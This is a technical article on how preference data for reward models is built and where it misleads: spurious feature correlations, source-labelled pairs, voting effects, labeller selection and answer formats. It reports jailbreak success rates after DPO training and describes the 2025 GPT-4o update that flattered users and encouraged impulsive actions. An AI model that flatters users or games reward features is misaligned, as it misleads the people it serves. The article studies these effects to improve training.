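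The second column helps to explain the loss. If one response is better in both respects, any positive weights on the two features predict the right winner, so the pair says little about how much each feature counts. Only conflicting pairs do that. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is:

share = ½ − arcsin(ρ) / π

At a correlation of 0.9, only the conflicting pairs, about one in seven, determine the weights, so a few unusual pairs can shift them a lot. More data of the same kind would eventually help, because it would include more conflicting pairs.

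The correlation between the two features is 0.63 across the full UltraFeedback dataset, so a developer who collects pairs without controlling for it should expect results like those in the third row. Both features in this experiment are desirable, so the error is only a wrong trade-off between them. If the second feature were length, the same error would reward padding.

### Pairing a stronger model's answers with the model's own

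Developers sometimes create a much stronger correlation by taking the chosen and rejected responses from different sources. A common shortcut is to skip the labellers and treat a stronger model's answer as chosen and the answer from the model being trained as rejected. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They used DPO to train six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and varied where the responses in each pair came from.

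They then tried to get harmful answers out of each trained model with 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection for this purpose. GPT-4o graded each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the average and range of the six models' success rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Average attack success | Range |
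|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one people chose in the original dataset | The model's own | The source | 57% | 31–69% |
| From a larger open model | The model's own | The source | 55% | 33–69% |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | The source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | A reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
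| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | A reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | A reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Models trained entirely on their own answers were the safest, while more than half of the attacks succeeded against those that had GPT-4o as a teacher. Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown this difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by no more than two points between sources of answers.

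An earlier result suggests why. If the chosen responses come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the best-fitting score measures how typical a response is of the first model. A policy can then raise its score by sounding like GPT-4o without becoming any safer. Two observations support this explanation. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model's own answers were used. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own barely overlapped, while its scores for the best and worst of the model's own answers overlapped considerably.

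Over all the models and sources, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate chosen and rejected responses moderately well, not when it did worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate may barely differ in safety or may have contradictory labels.

They also tried to find the feature responsible. The success rate was 51% with the starting dataset, 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they stripped out formatting such as list markers and speaker names, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, changes of this size could be chance. Length and format are the spurious features developers know best, but controlling for them didn't help here. Two models' answers can differ in many small ways, and a developer can't list them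 all in advance.

The experiment isolates the effect of the responses' source less cleanly than the researchers' summary implies. In the top three rows of the table, the labels came from a rule that picked GPT-4o's answer without comparing it to the model's own. Some of those labels were probably wrong, because the model's own answer was safer. The last two rows make a fairer comparison, since a reward model picked the best and worst responses in both. The gap between those rows is 8 points, compared with 40 between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. Most of the damage may therefore come from labeling responses by their source.

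A cruder measure, which checks replies for stock refusal phrases, reverses the order of the last two rows. By that measure, attacks succeeded 36% of the time after training on eleven models' answers and 54% after training on the model's own. The top three rows are at a disadvantage on both measures.

The finding is compatible with that of Li and Khashabi, who got better results by mixing the policy's responses with those of other models. They mixed whole pairs, so no pair compared a response from the policy with one from another model. A developer who wants several models' responses in a dataset can do the same, or at least make sure that labellers judge every pair and that each model's responses are sometimes rejected.

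### Changing one feature at a time

Pairs that differ in a single feature allow a direct test of whether a reward model rewards that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features:

- length, when the extra words add nothing
- structure, such as turning prose into a list
- jargon that the question doesn't need
- sycophancy, in the form of praise for the user and excessive agreement
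- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to show more of the feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as grammar or word choice, so they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature. They then paired the two rewritten versions, so that both answers had gone through the same process. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

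The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, a popular combination of several preference datasets. The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the padded answer higher in 60.1%. On vagueness and jargon, their scores went against the human majority more than half the time. This happened least often on structure, in about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too. A reward model's preference for lists is spurious only where people don't share it, and the model's scores alone can't show whether they do.

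The correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. On average, the reward models moderately favored features that people slightly disliked.

To find out where this attraction came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. That imbalance seems too small to explain the strong attraction to jargon, and the researchers suggest that reward models amplify small regularities in their data. Another possible explanation is that jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary pairs, so that labellers pick the technical answer for its content. In the rewritten pairs, people see jargon with no added content. A reward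 model trained only on ordinary pairs has had little opportunity to learn to tell jargon from expertise.

The researchers tried to repair the reward models by adding new training pairs. They selected pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept that response labelled as rejected. Training on these pairs, together with some from Chatbot Arena, reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed.

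Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the repair, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's and their preference for sycophancy was somewhat weaker, so weakening both preferences was a mistake.

The added pairs are likely to cause such overcorrection because the feature always appears in the rejected response, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. To teach irrelevance, a developer could add the feature to the chosen response in half of the pairs and to the rejected response in the other half. Before adding either set of pairs, the developer should ask people to judge a few dozen pairs that differ only in that feature. If people prefer responses with lists, for example, the reward model's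 preference for lists doesn't need correcting.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting, from the start, pairs of responses that differ in one chosen feature. They also suggest asking labellers to explain their choices, mainly where the model's estimate of which features are present is least certain.

### How the other responses can change the ranking

The choice of pairs can change the result even if labellers choose carefully and no spurious feature is involved. Suppose labellers have consistent but different tastes. Given three responses to a prompt, 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

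If labellers compare only A and B, A wins with 60% of the votes and gets the higher score. If they instead compare all three pairs equally often, as happens when a developer turns rankings into pairs, B scores higher than A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Share of labellers | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
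| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model now ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of labellers prefer B to A and none of them changed their mind about the two. In Xing's similar example, labellers overlooked differences that were hard to see. Here the reversal occurs even though labellers notice every difference.

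Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain the reversal with a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random response from the candidate set. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, the following holds for every response r:

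average over candidates z of σ(s(r) − s(z)) = Borda score of r

The left side increases with s(r), so the response with the highest Borda score also gets the highest reward. B's win rates against the other two responses add up to 140%, and A's add up to 120%. Much of B's total comes from its unanimous win over C, so including C affects whether A or B gets the higher reward.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues reproduced this in a trained language model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours from a population in which 60% ranked blue over red over green and 40% ranked red over green over blue. After reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted only to comparisons of blue and red, the language model almost never answered red. When the data also included green, which nobody ranked first, it answered red almost every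 time.

A developer might reasonably want either A or B to win. A beats each of the others in a direct vote, but 40% of labellers like it least, while B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring widely acceptable responses, at the risk of blandness. But it is hard to defend letting the winner depend on whether a language model happened to write C.

It also depends on how many versions of each answer the model wrote. In this example, A comes first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. Adding three rewordings of B, which labellers like exactly as much as the original, reduces C's share from a third to a sixth, so A overtakes B. Such near-duplicates are common among samples from one model.

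Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates and propose a weighted loss that is not. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss for each pair is then multiplied by both responses' weights:

weighted loss for a pair = weight(rA) × weight(rB) × ordinary loss

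Near-duplicate responses split the weight of their neighbourhood, so each copy counts for little. If A, B and C each represent a third of the possible responses, the four versions of B together get a third of the weight, and B comes first again. In a test with AI labellers and answers to a single prompt, adding near-duplicates changed the weighted scores much less than it changed the ordinary scores.

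The ranking can still be wrong even though the weights make it stable. The weights depend on a measure of distance between texts, usually between their numerical representations from a language model. If that measure gave C's neighbourhood less than a fifth of the space, A would win. The proof also assumes that people judge similar texts similarly, but two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in one digit and lie very close together, though only one is right. Weighting is therefore safer for advice and opinion than for questions with a single answer. For most datasets, removing near-duplicates before labelling would achieve much of the same effect.

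Other remedies avoid the Borda rule. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks responses by the number of direct votes they win, which puts A first. Recording only the majority's choice also discards the difference between a 60% majority and a unanimous one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues skip the scores and train the policy to give answers that no alternative would beat on average. Their policy answered blue whether or not the data included green. Exact copies don't affect that method, but near-duplicates still can.

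### Choosing which pairs to label

Eight responses make 28 pairs, and few developers can pay to label them all. They have to choose between pairs close in quality and pairs where one response is clearly better, between extreme pairs and random ones, and between a fixed plan and one that adapts as labels arrive.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives far more information about the difference between two responses' scores when the responses are closely matched. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time and 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time.

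The formula doesn't account for why the vote on a pair is close. Two rewordings of the same answer split the vote evenly, and a label on them is almost useless for judging anything else. A truthful answer that doesn't follow an instruction and an untruthful one that does may also split the vote, but that pair shows how much people care about truthfulness and about following instructions. The UltraFeedback experiment suggests looking for pairs of this second kind. Pairs with a clear winner are useful too, if the responses differ in only one feature that the developer wants to test.

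Many developers have a reward model score a set of responses and keep only the best and the worst. This produces clear differences with little effort, and it produced the safest models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, although they did not compare it with random pairs from the same samples. But it also turns any bias of the scorer into a correlation in the data. Suppose quality and length are independent and equally variable, and the scorer gives them equal weight. In random pairs, differences in quality and length are uncorrelated. In pairs made from the best and worst of four responses, their correlation is about 0.43 (assuming normal distributions), and with sixteen responses it is about 0.73. Even if human labellers judge these pairs perfectly, a reward model trained on them will still have trouble distinguishing quality from length.

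A developer who uses extreme pairs should therefore check how much the best and worst responses differ in length and format, and add random pairs if the difference is large.

Active selection goes further and uses the labels collected so far to pick the next pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual methods waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of:

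remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated score difference|

Suppose the estimated difference is 3 for one pair, with a margin of error of 2, and 0.2 for another, with a margin of 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but it is clearly positive. The rule chooses the second pair because its winner is still unknown. In theory, this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one constructed case with 100 unrelated pairs, one of which has a difference ten times smaller than the rest, a standard method needs on the order of 10,000 labels and this rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

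Across 50 runs on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. It also did best on a second test, in which the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun trained only a simple final layer on top of a fixed language model. This makes margins of error easy to calculate, but developers usually train the whole model.

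In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found a still larger advantage in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden values and paired them as in a chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records. Their best method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. But no people or language models took part, and the aim was to rank 100 items thoroughly. A preference dataset usually has only a handful of responses to each of thousands of prompts, which leaves much less room for tournament-style pairing.

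By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found the extra complexity of active selection hard to justify. It compared random selection with an uncertainty-based method in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and an AI judge labels some of the pairs. Both methods had the same number of labels. The result doesn't directly contradict that of Zhao and Jun, because the uncertainty-based method ends by choosing pairs with the *largest* gap in the model's implied scores, which is almost the reverse of their rule. Together, the studies show that active selection can help under favourable conditions, but not that it will help in a typical project.

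Active selection also changes how often each response appears in the data. When labellers' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, this can change the ranking, as it did with A, B and C. For most projects, it is safer to label mainly random pairs, after removing near-duplicates, and to reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for pairs in which desirable features conflict, though no study has established that proportion. The developer should also keep some pairs of each kind out of training and use them to test the reward model on each kind separately.

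## Choosing labellers, instructions and answer scales

The same pair of responses can get different labels depending on who judges it, what the developer asks them to judge and which answers the form allows. Each of these choices can bias a dataset even if its prompts and responses are ideal.

### Who gives the labels

According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. Screening can make such a workforce resemble its employer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues labelled some texts themselves, then favoured contractors who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. They could not hire by demographic group for legal reasons. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, notes that 75% of these contractors were under 35 and 90% had a university degree. OpenAI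 had trained a different group for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and those labellers were more likely to be White and American.

| Dataset | Labellers | Location | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | Agreement with the researchers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 contractors | 77 countries or regions | Degree, work experience or fluency for specialist prompts |
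| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | Born in 75 countries | Quotas by country, census matching in the UK and US |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid labellers | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Labelling platform, with training and attention tests |
| Chatbot Arena | Millions of volunteers | Anywhere | None |

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used specialist labellers. Science prompts went to people with a relevant degree, coding prompts to people who had worked as software engineers, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. They could all search the web but were not allowed to use a language model. The groups also differed geographically, although this was not a requirement. Americans made up 57% of the labellers for general prompts but 25% for coding, where 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. A reward model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns about code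 and about essays from different populations.

Labellers described as experts can have less expertise, or cover fewer subjects, than the description suggests. The 58 "expert-level" labellers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) were mostly graduate students. HelpSteer3's guidelines instructed labellers to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so its specialists provide no expert judgement on those subjects.

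Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to reflect whole populations instead. They recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid £9 an hour. They recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran separate studies in 33 countries so that no region would dominate. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Few other datasets have such profiles, so *PRISM-X* (2026) used this one for experiments on personalised models.

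Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per labeller, against 19 in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues paid labellers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. A subset of 2,215 labellers is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries.

Volunteers are cheaper and far more numerous. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena has collected over 3 million votes. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. But the voters change from month to month, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that their standards have risen. If so, a vote that both answers are bad means something different in 2026 than it did in 2023, though votes for one answer over the other may be less affected.

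### How much the group matters

Volunteers seem to miss more factual errors than experts do. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had experts re-judge a sample of comparisons that volunteers had judged on the site. The volunteers agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The paper attributes this gap mostly to factual errors that the volunteers overlooked.

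Labellers' backgrounds can also affect their ratings on contested questions. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models in PRISM separately for different groups of participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences are probably noise, because even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

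GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the labellers, because PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies and limited responses to about 50 words. Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers have opposite preferences about refusals, but they also had different tasks. PRISM participants who happened to ask the same thing provide better evidence of the labellers' effect. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Across such groups of matching prompts, people still preferred different responses.

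Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a model chosen by one group suits other people. They drew groups from the representative American and British samples and let each group pick the model it rated highest. Models chosen by 100 random Americans generally suited the country better than models chosen by 100 American men or by ten random people. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models with slightly higher average ratings across the population than mixed groups did, but non-white Americans were worse off with those choices, which the overall average doesn't show.

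No choice of labellers would have produced a model that suited everyone. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice less than half the time when they saw it alongside three others.

### Personal preference or written criteria

Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so they moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" by their own standards. HelpSteer3's labellers worked from several pages of criteria ranked by priority, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They were normally not supposed to consider length or complexity.

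In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Labellers should prefer the first answer, even though it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner. A participant in PRISM could have chosen either answer for any reason.

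A label therefore means something different in each dataset. In PRISM, it records that a particular person liked one response more. That preference is hard to dispute, but other people may not share it, so anyone using the data needs to know who the person was. In HelpSteer3, a label records the labeller's judgement that one response better meets NVIDIA's criteria. A supervisor can check that judgement, and it should depend more on the labeller's skill than on their tastes.

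Written criteria add the preferences of whoever wrote them. When two responses seem tied, HelpSteer3's labellers "should slightly prefer the shorter one". A reward model can learn to slightly favour shorter responses as a result, which would be a bias if users wanted more detail. Another passage only calls it "acceptable" to decide a tie on length, so two careful labellers could follow different rules. The guidelines also take two points off for answering a Chinese question in English, but four for answering it in Japanese, on the grounds that "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English", an assumption many people who write in Chinese would dispute.

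Labellers appear to follow such instructions. The coding group had to check whether programs contained enough comments, and 38% of their written reasons mention length or detail, compared with 31% of those for general prompts. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

Written criteria are easiest to justify where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities of a model were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, and most people gave similar ratings. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. A developer could reasonably give labellers written criteria for facts and code, and ask for their personal preferences on advice and opinion.

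Developers should store each label with the version of the instructions that applied. *Decoding Alignment* notes that OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT changed during the project, so its early and late labels may not mean quite the same thing.

### Choices and ratings

In the simplest format, labellers only choose the better response. In a graded choice, they also indicate how much better it is. Lambert gives examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. With ratings, labellers score each response separately. PRISM's slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

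Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings, despite the usual objections, partly because a developer can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse. But the resulting rankings can differ from the choices people make when they compare responses directly. In an early test, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared human ratings of single responses, from 1 to 7, with separate human choices between pairs of the same responses, where "equal" was an option. The two formats agreed in only 41% of 500 comparisons, counting a tie in both as agreement.

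The two formats gave different results in about 60% of comparisons. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14%.

Much of the disagreement between ratings and choices may also have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three other people, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and choices agreed about 63% of the time. Switching formats therefore produced roughly as much disagreement as asking another person in the same format.

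The answer format affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the picks by choosing between responses, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

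Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same labellers rate two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then choose between them on a graded scale. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This doesn't show that the format hardly matters, because the labellers had just given their ratings, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and discarded the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. HelpSteer3's guidelines, which build on HelpSteer2's, require the preference to be consistent with the helpfulness ratings.

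Comparisons revealed preferences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Two answers can both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale without being equally good.

### Ties and strength of preference

HelpSteer2's form had no option for a tie because the researchers wanted labellers to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. In 22% of the tasks, the labellers' answers still averaged about zero, which amounts to a tie, and the researchers left these tasks out of training.

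Leaving out ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 36 of 100 people prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A's share is 56% and the gap is 0.24. A forced choice gives about the same result as half votes if undecided people pick at random. If they share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the forced choice adds a bias.

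Some forms let people reject both responses. Arena has a button for "both are bad", and HelpSteer's labellers could mark both responses as invalid. This is one of the few ways a comparison can show whether a response is good in absolute terms. HelpSteer3 excludes every sample that received such a label, but a developer who needs to compare scores across prompts should keep those samples.

Developers often collect strength of preference and then discard it too. Suppose that 60% of labellers find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. In a binary dataset, A wins. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 3, the average favours B by 0.6. B may be the better choice if A contains a serious error that most people missed or didn't mind. But this calculation works only if "much better" means the same to everyone, which may not be true across HelpSteer3's two vendors.

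Wang and colleagues tested two ways to keep the preference strengths in HelpSteer2-Preference when training a reward model. In the table, d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The results are scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the right response. In the last column, training started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

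| Loss for one pair | Trained on preferences only | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| −log σ(d), strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| −log σ(d − m), strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| −m · log σ(d), strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin pushes the reward model to separate the scores by more than m. The weight counts a "much better" pair three times. Weighting raised scores by about a point in both columns, while the margin made little difference. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so ratings and preferences were about equally useful alone and slightly better together. These are small gains on a benchmark that NVIDIA's team later abandoned, partly because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum. They justify storing the grades, which cost little extra to collect, but don't show that every project should train on them.

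### Asking for reasons

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among six grades carries up to 2.6 bits. Asking for a reason could add more. If a labeller had eight equally likely reasons for preferring a response, naming the right one would add three bits. The reason could also show which of two features that often occur together, such as a correct dosage and a detailed answer, led to the preference.

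HelpSteer's labellers wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice. In HelpSteer3, 49% of these explanations contain words related to correctness, 50% to clarity and 31% to length. Community Alignment also includes reasons for individual comparisons, and its makers had people audit them to check the labellers' work.

It is less clear how to train on reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2-Preference to write a justification and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to name only the better response scored 90.0. Ordinary reward models scored higher still. Learning to imitate the explanations apparently didn't help the model use them to choose between responses.

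*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasons for preferences in the training loss. Its experiments use recordings of a simulated robot's movements (trajectories) rather than chat. In one task, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training, so the choices alone did not show whether size or colour mattered. The reason given for each choice was that the cube was larger.

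Their method turns the reason into a direction, ψ, in the space of numbers that the reward model uses to represent a trajectory. It then splits a trajectory's representation φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ = φ_reason + φ_rest, where φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

In the version that worked best on the cubes, training makes the first part account for the choice and pushes the second part to give both trajectories the same score. Using colour then does little to reduce the reward model's training loss.

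The researchers tested it with the colours swapped. A standard reward model trained on the same two tasks ranked 60% of the trajectory pairs correctly, and the new method ranked 82%. Adding a second loss for the reason gave only 62%, so how the reasons were used mattered. The new method still reached 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs had reasons. However, it did worse than the standard model on pulling the larger cube, scoring 86% against 91%.

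A program produced all the choices and reasons in these experiments, with no human participants, and in the cube tasks the reason was always true and always the same. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive. A person swayed by an answer's length may sincerely write that it was thorough, which would reinforce the bias. The finding about sparse reasons is still worth testing on chat data, because a developer could afford to ask for careful explanations on a quarter of the pairs.

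### Ratings from product users

Developers of popular chatbots also get labels from the people who use them. Some products occasionally show users two responses and let them pick the better one. More often, users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Lambert notes that such data can be noisy, and describes having to choose between two ChatGPT responses with almost the same content.

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response without seeing an alternative, so the rating may depend on how hard the question was as well as how good the answer is. The ratings come only from users who bother to click, who probably had stronger reactions than the rest. They also usually click before they have acted on the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up immediately, but that rating won't reflect how the decision turned out.

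On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

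OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift.

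For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer −1 and the thumbs signal scores it +2. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the combined score is −0.7. If the split is 60% to 40%, the combined score is +0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery even though neither signal's score has changed.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called the account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

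OpenAI's tests before the launch had a related weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users. Its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, the same sort of feedback that had helped to train the model, so a preference for flattery would have made the update look better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users had seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

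Thumbs ratings can still help developers find prompts that a model handles badly, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could send those prompts, with the user's consent, to independent labellers who compare new responses and check the facts. The ratings would then influence which prompts enter the dataset, but users' momentary approval would no longer decide which response is preferred.

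## Telling labelling error from real disagreement

When two labellers choose different responses to the same prompt, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Developers want to remove mistakes, but a difference in taste is information about the people the chatbot will serve. To tell them apart, a developer has to measure both how often different labellers agree and how often one labeller makes the same choice when shown a pair again.

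### Agreement with others and with oneself

Suppose two groups of labellers judge responses A and B. In the first group, everyone prefers A, but each person picks B by mistake 20% of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B. In either group, two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate which group it has hired. It can tell by asking everyone a second time, because people in the first group repeat their own choice 68% of the time, while people in the second always do.

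More generally, let q be one labeller's probability of choosing A. If the labeller's first answer doesn't influence the second, then:

self-agreement − agreement between labellers = 2 × variance of q across labellers

The difference between how often annotators agree with themselves when they label a pair twice and how often they agree with each other is zero if everyone has the same probability of choosing response A, and it grows as their tastes diverge. To calculate it, a developer needs both agreement rates for the same pairs, but few preference datasets include repeat labels from the same annotator.

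Most of them report only agreement between labellers, often corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.43. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). James's (2026) guide to agreement measures, *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements, because missing or unbalanced labels can affect the agreement score.

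The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on its labels, and attributes most of its own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. The agreement rate supports neither conclusion. A model can match the labels more often than the labellers match one another. For example, in both groups above, the labellers agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches 80% of the labels. Low agreement also can't show whether a pair is ambiguous or the experts made mistakes.

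Agreement between labellers is commonly 60% to 75% for preference labels. In *TaP* (2025), it was close to 80% on a sample of 300 pairs. Figures for how often labellers agree with their own earlier choices are much rarer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one, from a study in which people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

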